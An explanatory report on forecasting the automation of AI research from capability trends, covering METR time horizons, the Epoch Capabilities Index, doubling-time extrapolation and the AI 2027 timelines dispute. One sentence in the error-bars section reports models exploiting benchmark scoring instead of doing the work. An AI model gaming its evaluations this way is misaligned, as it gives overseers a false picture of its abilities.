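# Forecasting the automation of AI research from capability trends

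## What is being forecast and how AI progress is measured

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work in AI research and development that people used to do. Some of it has already happened. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading AI companies. Many forecasters want to know when such systems will do most or all of the work, and they usually estimate the date by extrapolation. They fit a curve to past measurements of AI ability, extend it, and find when it crosses a level that seems high enough for AI to do the research. But the past progress that the curve measures came mostly from human researchers. If AI takes over the research, the process behind the curve changes, and the curve may bend just as it nears the event it is being used to predict. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete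 Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) warned that automated research would be more likely to speed up their own trend than to slow it down.

Before extrapolating a trend, a forecaster also has to decide which event counts as automation and which measure of AI progress to use, and both choices are harder than they look.

### What AI research consists of

At a company that builds large models, researchers choose which ideas to try, write code for experiments, run it on clusters of chips, and judge whether the results justify a larger trial. The work also includes many less glamorous tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, attempts to list them all in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. Its entry for computer research scientists starts with analyzing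 problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", a description broad enough to cover nearly everything a programmer does.

Epoch's researchers used a much finer breakdown, with over sixty tasks in six categories. The "Run" category includes watching training runs for trouble, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping the public service online. They rated each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) through 3 (AI does large chunks under close human direction) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). They also tried to split tasks more finely where the work calls for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about that part.

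The ratings are subjective, as Epoch's researchers admit. Still, a count of automated tasks would measure what forecasters care about more directly than a benchmark score does. Its main weakness is that the tasks are based on how people do research. AI systems that share information in some other way may never need to write a memo summarizing their findings, so a low score on memo writing would not limit their research.

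*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by academic economists, tracks human labor, data and several uses of computing power as inputs to research. Experimental compute is the chip time researchers use to test ideas, inference compute runs finished models (including models that help with the research), and training compute is used to make the next model. In the paper's account, research mainly produces algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the training compute needed for a given capability falls. By one simple measure, the training compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms and more training compute together yield more capable models, which then help find better algorithms.

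### Automation and acceleration

Talk of "AI building AI" can refer to any of four situations, and people slide between them without noticing.

The mildest outcome being forecast is that AI does some research tasks. This alone implies little about how much faster research would go. If AI did half of a project's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish twice as fast, and no further improvement on the automated half would make it any faster.

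A far stronger condition is that AI can do all of the tasks, which Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatability. They define it as AI autonomously making improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The condition concerns only what AI is able to do, so companies could still employ people in research after it is met, because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

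An acceleration factor measures how much faster progress has become by dividing the current rate of progress by the rate in some earlier period. A factor of 2 might come from AI assistance, or equally from a company hiring many more people and buying many more chips, and you can't tell which from the factor alone.

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the case in which AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as labor and training compute.

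These situations don't have to arrive together or in order. Progress at a fully automated laboratory could still slow if each new idea were harder to find than the last. Epoch's researchers also point out that runaway progress could begin well before full automation, because AI would already be giving researchers a lot of uplift, meaning extra output per person.

### How far a definition can move a date

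Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI timelines for years, writes in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

Cotra considers AI research fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all of its technical staff and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the 25% threshold "pretty arbitrary" and explores in the essay what happens as it changes.

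In every major industry so far, removing the people would cut output by 100%, since even a machine like a combine harvester needs an operator. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when this loss first drops below 100%, so that machines alone could make some progress, however slowly. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. The 25% test falls somewhat beyond parity.

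The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines need not add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Farms without machinery would probably lose well over 90% of their yield, and farms without people would lose all of it. So a company could truthfully report that its research would collapse without AI even if the AI could not do any research alone.

In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had not reached adequacy, but would not have been totally shocked to learn that it had, and expected it within the next couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years. The full essay, which first appeared on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, predicts supremacy within a year of parity, because parity would increase the number of researchers working on AI from thousands to millions. Cotra could therefore have answered "possibly already" or "around 2031"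 when asked when AI research will be automated, depending on whether "automated" meant adequacy or supremacy. Two forecasters whose dates are five years apart may likewise differ only in what they mean by the word.

The milestones are easier to define than to observe. No company would hand its research to barely adequate AI systems while its human staff were far better, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. No leading company is going to run the firing test either, so outsiders have to estimate its result, and their estimates would depend on how long they imagined waiting after the staff left.

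Definitions also change within a single team. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions from six decades of writing. In April 2025 the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* defined a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that can do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. By December 2025 some of the same people required it to be 30 times faster, with 30 times more agents. The team's earlier and later dates for that milestone therefore refer to somewhat different events.

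### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" refers to a feedback loop in which more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI, but people disagree about how strong the loop has to be. Two researchers at METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks, sorted the competing uses in a short note. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the phrase to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, use it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

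Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends almost entirely on the definition. Under the loosest one, it began long ago, but Cunningham and colleagues observe that this definition would cover almost any technology in human history. Under Favaro and Clark's definition, it had not begun when they wrote in June 2026. Clark used the term in both senses that month, and distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity gains start to compound.

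Related terms are also used inconsistently. According to Cunningham's survey, the economist William Nordhaus defined a "singularity" as economic growth of 20% a year, which doubles the economy in just under four years. Another economist, Robin Hanson, used the same word for an economy that doubles in between a week and a month.

Cunningham and colleagues respond by replacing "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term with four narrower ones. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs later become its inputs. R&D automatability and self-sustaining acceleration have the meanings given above. They keep "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's phrase from 1965, for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This change seems right for forecasting, because a date for "recursive self-improvement" is close to meaningless without a definition, whereas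 someone could in principle check a date for self-sustaining acceleration.

### The time horizon

Once forecasters have chosen an event, they need a measure of AI progress to extrapolate. The most widely used is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs.

Kwa and colleagues built the measure from 170 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between one minute and thirty hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine learning research. The team timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience on most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks it used researchers' estimates. Each AI model then attempted each task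 about eight times, and the team scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

For each model, the team fitted a curve relating the chance of success to task length:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At a ratio of five, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetric, 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks.

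By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Each figure has a large error, but the errors tend to push all models in the same direction. For example, a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend, which is what forecasters mostly need, more than any single point on it. That slope is a doubling roughly every seven months.

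A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, so a model may reliably succeed on some and reliably fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization's running page of results, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

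The professionals METR timed also had no prior knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested real tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI's performance fitted the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take 7 to 24 minutes for someone who knows the code well, as researchers at a leading AI company know theirs.

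The tasks are self-contained and computer-gradable, while much of research is neither. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, though they improved on them at a similar rate. Horizons also vary widely between fields. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, one of its main creators at METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. According to the same note, the suite has no tasks involving back-and-forth with a person, so it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project under a manager's usual guidance or entirely alone.

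The most serious problem for extrapolation is that the data are weakest at the recent end of the curve, where horizons are longest. Forecasters extend the curve from there, and any change of trend would first appear there. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May METR added a notice to the running page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

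### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), doesn't require timing people. It puts many existing benchmarks on one scale. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. But if some models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the hard one is. This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) first did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. By mid-2026, the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

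The mathematics comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, meaning how sharply it separates models near its own level. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. A statistical fit finds all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, as the set of values that best explains the whole table of scores.

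WeirdML and ARC-AGI illustrate the effect of slope. They have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same ten-point improvement would therefore look much larger to someone watching only ARC-AGI than to someone watching only WeirdML.

The size of a point is harder to interpret. Epoch sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capable than 130. Treating two ten-point steps as equal also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, and could make a steady trend look like an accelerating one. In the index's favor, Ho and colleagues found that capabilities rose roughly in a straight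 line over time, even though the fit doesn't use release dates.

The index also reduces each model to one number. This works better than one might expect, but Ho and colleagues found systematic errors: several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests geography from images. The index does not account for speed or price. Flaws in the benchmarks, such as faulty questions or a tilt toward mathematics and reasoning, also affect the index. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, for its own models.

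The ECI and the time horizon show mostly the same trend, although progress looks steady on a chart of the first and explosive on a chart of the second. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale closely tracks the *logarithm* of the time horizon ($R^2 = 0.85$, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On the paper's original scale, each gain of about 0.19 corresponds to a doubling of the horizon, so the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65) corresponds to a horizon nearly fifty times longer. The shape of a curve is therefore poor evidence of whether AI progress is "exponential", because much of that shape comes from the choice of axis. A bend away from the curve's own past trend is more informative.

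### From a score to a share of research

Neither measure records how much AI research AI systems do. Epoch's researchers worry that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. They note that fine-tuning a small model, which a benchmark can test, is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

There is also no simple way to convert a time horizon into a research speedup. METR warned in a January note that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take people more work to fix. Estimating the speedup would require measuring how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, for tasks of different lengths and models of different ability.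 Those measurements would have to come from screen recordings or detailed logs from coding tools, because benchmark scores don't include them.

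## How a capability curve is turned into a date

Forecasters lack a way to convert time horizons into research speedups, so those who want a date usually pick a horizon that seems long enough for AI to do research without people, then find the year when METR's trend reaches it. The calculation is simple, and people disagree mostly about its three inputs and whether the trend will continue at the same rate.

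### The steps

The horizon has grown by multiplication, so forecasters plot its logarithm, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. If the horizon is $h_0$ at date $t_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, then

$$\log_2 h(t) = \log_2 h_0 + \frac{t-t_0}{d}$$

and it reaches a chosen level $H$ at

$$t^* = t_0 + d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h_0}.$$

The logarithm on the right is the number of doublings remaining. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, works through the whole procedure. It fits one line to leading models since 2023 and another to models since 2019, leaving out any model whose horizon exceeds 16 hours. It then extends both lines to horizons of a workday (8 hours), a workweek (40), a work month (167) and a work year (2,000).

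Forecasters have to choose the level that counts as automated research, because the data don't determine it. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to tasks that take a person a month of work, and claimed only that AI would then be able to automate many software tasks of that length. People who want a date for automated research often use a work year instead, reasoning that a system able to finish a year-long machine learning project alone is close to being a researcher.

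### METR's doubling time

For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. They noted that o3 lay further above the trend line than chance would easily explain. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on the enlarged task suite, gave even shorter doubling times.

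The newest estimate is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the estimated doubling time is roughly 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

| Models included | Doubling time | Source |
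|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166 to 240) | Kwa and colleagues |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days (129 to 211) | METR |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days (107 to 161) | METR |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | METR |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | Faisal |

Some of the speed-up came from changing the test. On the new tasks, METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The starting year also matters. With the new tasks, the doubling time is 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024.

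*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

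The leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached about an hour in early 2025. A trend line starting in 2023 or 2024 includes the stretch, so it probably overstates the pace of underlying progress. But the relationship is close to a straight line above 30 minutes, so the easy stretch can't explain why horizons have kept doubling quickly since early 2025.

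The doubling time holds up well against errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for failed human attempts, tasks that few people tried, and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the times for long tasks more than for short ones and so change the slope of the trend.

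### Two thresholds and two doubling times

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, roughly METR's measurement for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A work year is 125 times longer, or about seven doublings away ($\log_2 125 \approx 7$). A work month is 10.4 times longer, or about 3.4 doublings away.

| Level | Doublings needed | At 213 days each | At 105 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 2.0 years (spring 2028) | 1.0 year (spring 2027) |
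| Work year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 4.1 years (spring 2030) | 2.0 years (spring 2028) |

The slower rate is the original seven-month trend, and the faster one is close to METR's November figure. Two forecasters could both predict spring 2028 if one expects slow growth and thinks a one-month task horizon is enough, while the other expects fast growth and thinks a one-year horizon is needed.

Requiring higher reliability also makes the forecast date later. A forecaster who wants the AI to succeed 80% of the time must start from a horizon about five times shorter, which adds 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the fast rate and sixteen at the slow one. Even 80% may be too low for research that runs unattended, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

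### Error bars

The usual way to put error bars on a date is to resample the data. Kwa and colleagues drew new sets of task families, tasks and attempts at random from their data 10,000 times and refitted the line each time, which shows how much the result depends on the tasks they happened to have. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples the models instead, so its error bands leave out uncertainty about the tasks. The "90% intervals" of two forecasts can therefore cover different sources of uncertainty.

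A forecaster has to start from the newest models, whose time horizons have the widest confidence intervals. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

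To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software tasks in the suite longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. With so few left, a handful of results can change the estimate substantially. *How to game the METR plot* described the same problem at an earlier stage of the test, when only 14 tasks fell in the relevant range and one or two extra successes noticeably raised a model's horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

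Even a wide interval on the starting point moves the date by only months. At 105 days per doubling, starting from 8.5 hours instead of 16 delays the work-year milestone by about three months, and starting from 55 hours brings it forward by six. Changing the doubling time from 105 days to 213 delays it by two years. However, the uncertain recent points also affect the estimated doubling time, especially in fits that begin in 2024.

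METR's November suite has much longer tasks, which should help, though Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates. Timing people on month-long tasks is slow and expensive, so the reliance on estimates will probably get worse as horizons grow.

Resampling also assumes that the trend line stays straight. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues' simple extrapolation had the horizon reaching one work month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If GPT-6 Astra is at about 40 hours and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach one work month around mid-2027, a year before that interval begins. Kwa and colleagues warned that the trend might change, but their interval could not account for such a change.

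### When each doubling takes less time than the last

On a logarithmic chart, a curve that bends upward is superexponential: the doublings themselves get faster. In a common version, each takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 105 days, the next takes 94.5, then about 85, and the total for $n$ doublings is a geometric sum:

$$105\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 105 \cdot \frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{1-0.9} = 1050\,(1-0.9^{\,n}).$$

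Seven doublings take about 548 days, or 1.5 years, compared with 2.0 years at a constant pace. Because $0.9^n$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 1,050 days, a little under three years. Twenty doublings, which would raise the horizon from 16 hours to more than 8,000 work years, would take 922 days.

An infinite horizon makes sense if an AI system can do anything a skilled person can do, however long the task, because its success rate then doesn't fall to half at any length. The formula has no other physical meaning, and its final date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the reduction is 5% instead, seven doublings take about 1.7 years and the horizon becomes infinite later, at 5.75 years. Over the first three doublings, the 5% and 10% versions differ by about two weeks, far too little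 to detect with a few model releases a year and intervals as wide as METR's.

### Several curves through the same points

According to METR's running page of results, METR fits a straight line on a log scale because, for models up to March 2025, it fitted the horizon data much better than either linear growth or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. That was a fair reading of the data then. Growth has since been faster, and several curves can now fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

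The four measurements rise from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (February 2019) to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), about two hours for o3 (April 2025) and 16 hours for Mythos Preview (April 2026).

One curve that fits is a bent line, in which the time horizon doubles every 213 days until autumn 2024 and every 105 days after that. It passes through the first and last points and gives horizons of 4.2 minutes for GPT-4 and 92 minutes for o3, both within METR's intervals.

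A smooth superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 6% less time than the last, fits at least as well. If the next doubling takes 105 days, the curve gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and two hours for o3, and puts GPT-2 within about three weeks of its release date.

The bent line reaches a work year in spring 2028 and then continues at the same pace. The smooth curve reaches it around the end of 2027 and goes to infinity about three years later. If the fast stretch was temporary and growth returns to one doubling every 213 days, the date is spring 2030.

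S-shaped curves are even harder to rule out. A logistic curve grows exponentially at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling $K$. At height $h$, it is below the matching exponential by a fraction $h/K$. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours and a current horizon of 16 hours, the gap is 1.6%, while METR's uncertainty range for Mythos Preview's horizon spans a factor of more than six. So we can't tell from the data whether the curve will soon reach a work year or level off before then. METR rejects the logistic fit because it has seen no sign of slowing, and adds that tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the curve, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

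Since the data points don't determine which curve is right, forecasters argue about what causes the growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, attributed much of the fast growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Companies had been increasing the computing power for this training from a small base, and they can't keep multiplying it so quickly once it takes up a large share of the total. The post therefore forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* described the same increase as a one-time catch-up that would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year if it ended soon.

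The argument was reasonable, but the return to seven-month doublings had not happened by November 2026. The November doubling time was 3.6 months, almost the same as the 3.5 months from which *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown, though the comparison is loose because the task suites differ.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known dispute over the shape of the curve concerns the *AI 2027* scenario. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and colleagues published a timelines forecast alongside it in April 2025. They put 2027 among the most likely years for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding part of AI research far faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineers. One of the forecast's two methods extended METR's horizon trend.

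This method used the same ingredients as the worked example above, but the forecasters gave ranges for most of them, including the doubling time and the horizon needed. A computer then drew values from those ranges many times and recorded the date each draw produced. The forecasters gave somewhat under half the probability to the superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and most of the rest to the plain exponential. Their main reasons for expecting an upward bend were that growth seemed to have sped up in 2024, and that the horizon has to become infinite at some point if AI is going to match people on tasks of any length.

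*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a physicist who blogs as titotal, mainly criticizes the superexponential curve. The sum of the curve's doubling times has a fixed limit, so the starting horizon has little effect on the forecast date. With the numbers used above, the curve goes from 16 hours to a work year in 1.5 years. If today's best AI could manage only one-minute tasks, but the next doubling still took 105 days, the curve would reach a work year in 2.4 years. On a plain exponential, the same lower starting point would delay the date by almost three years. The superexponential forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

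Titotal also ran the curve backward and found that it didn't match METR's earlier measurements. A curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last doesn't fit the data to 2026 either. Run back from 16 hours, it puts the two-second horizon in 2015, more than three years before GPT-2. The curve might have started bending only recently, but then the historical trend provides no support for the 10% figure.

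Titotal also complained that a graph the AI 2027 team had shared publicly did not come from the model. Titotal fitted several other curves to METR's data points, each with its own plausible story about the future, and argued that with so few points and so many adjustable numbers, the simulations made what was really a judgment look rigorous.

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. They agreed that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, promised to fix most of them, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. Despite these problems, they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They argued that publishing an imperfect model was better than publishing none, and said critics were welcome to build a better one.

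Titotal's criticism of the model seems right, and so does the reply's claim that an early date is still possible. A forecaster could reach 2027 or 2028 without the superexponential curve, using a plain exponential and a modest threshold, as the table of worked dates shows. The critique removed only the impression that the data favored the superexponential curve.

Later measurements have not settled the matter. In August 2025 a commenter on the thread *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the superexponential line on the AI 2027 site projected four hours by the end of the year, which would have required more than three doublings in under five months. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's November report on Anthropic as showing that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, several months ahead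 of the scenario. Both can be true, because the horizon and the pace of research are different quantities.

### Whether a long horizon means the ability to do research

All of these dates assume that an AI that can do very long tasks like METR's can also do research. In METR's original tasks, someone has already decided what is worth doing and how to tell whether it worked, and those decisions are a large part of research. On this view, being able to finish a year-long project alone is necessary for doing research but not enough, because researchers also have to choose the project.

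Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while those of models a year earlier were clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend to them yet. Models also fell short on real office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

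Naam (2026) tried to quantify the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam estimated models' 80% horizons on METR's scale from their Epoch Capabilities Index scores, then compared them with horizons that OpenAI and Google had calculated from their own employees' work. The METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 110 times too high by either company's figure.

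Much of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. METR's times come from newcomers, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the code, while OpenAI's figures refer to its own researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of the delegated tasks that take researchers two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's suite. That factor of 13 is well within the range that familiarity with the code could produce. At 80% reliability, familiarity would still leave a factor of between 2 and 8 unexplained.

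A constant gap between benchmark and real research horizons would only delay the forecast date. If research horizons were always 33 times shorter, the forecaster would need to add five doublings, or about a year and a half at 105 days each. A growing gap would be a much bigger problem, because research horizons would then double more slowly than benchmark horizons, and the forecast would be using the wrong doubling time. Naam says the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but an internal series is better evidence about research than additional benchmark points.

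Cotra raises the possibility that the work-year threshold is much too high. Teams almost always break a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks, write down how the pieces fit together, and work on them in parallel. If AI systems can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the project and assign the pieces to others, and together they might make steady progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because someone has to understand the whole project to divide it well, and dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months. But AI systems are cheap to run and can do tedious work, so they could keep far more detailed records than people do, and the approach could work for a surprising share of software.

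The level that matters could therefore be well above or below a work year, and early evidence about the lower levels has already surprised people. *METR Time Horizons* included a guess that models would need horizons of about six months to double the speed of AI companies' research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR found in November that capabilities at Anthropic were already improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The best public models had measured horizons of about a week. Either Anthropic's internal models are far ahead of the public ones, or AI can speed up research a great deal at much shorter horizons than forecasters had assumed.

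## Why a feedback loop can invalidate a fitted curve

The dates in the worked examples all depend on doubling times that METR measured while people did most of the research. If AI has begun to speed that research up, the measured rate may be the wrong one to extend, and more data of the same kind won't help much. Futurists made this argument about computer chips decades before anyone measured a time horizon, and it is short enough to write out in full:

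1. A fitted curve is a good guide to the future only while the process that generated the data stays the same.
2. Past AI progress came mainly from human researchers, whose ability did not depend on how capable AI was.
3. If AI systems take over the research, the amount of research that gets done depends on AI capability, which is the thing the curve measures.
4. So automation changes the process, and the old curve need not continue.

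The conclusion is only about how much the curve is worth as evidence. A forecaster who accepts it loses the best reason for expecting horizons to keep doubling every few months, and gets no new curve to use instead. Progress could speed up, continue at the old rate, or slow down because some other input ran short at the same time. Predicting an explosion requires at least two more claims, that each gain in capability produces a large enough further gain and that nothing else holds research back. The four steps of the argument don't depend on an explosion, though some people reject the whole argument because they find one implausible.

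A weakness of the argument is that no process stays exactly the same. Since 2019 AI companies have bought far more chips and changed how they train models, and METR's trend still looks roughly exponential, though with a doubling time about half as long. So the argument holds only if automation is a bigger change than those, or a different kind of change. The feedback loop is the reason to think it is a different kind, because a more capable AI researcher helps to build its successor, whereas hiring a human researcher doesn't make the next one any better.

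Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a physical example of a curve that stopped predicting what came next. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks and slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Extending the graph would have predicted the same result for the next pull, but pulling the rod out another twelve inches raised the average number of new neutrons per neutron to 1.0006. Because this was above one, the level kept growing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. Those fourteen doublings multiplied the level by more than 16,000. Fermi had announced that the level would not flatten this time, because he had a theory of how neutrons behaved in addition to the earlier measurements. Yudkowsky concedes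 that nobody has a comparable theory of AI research.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

The idea of the loop goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. According to *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

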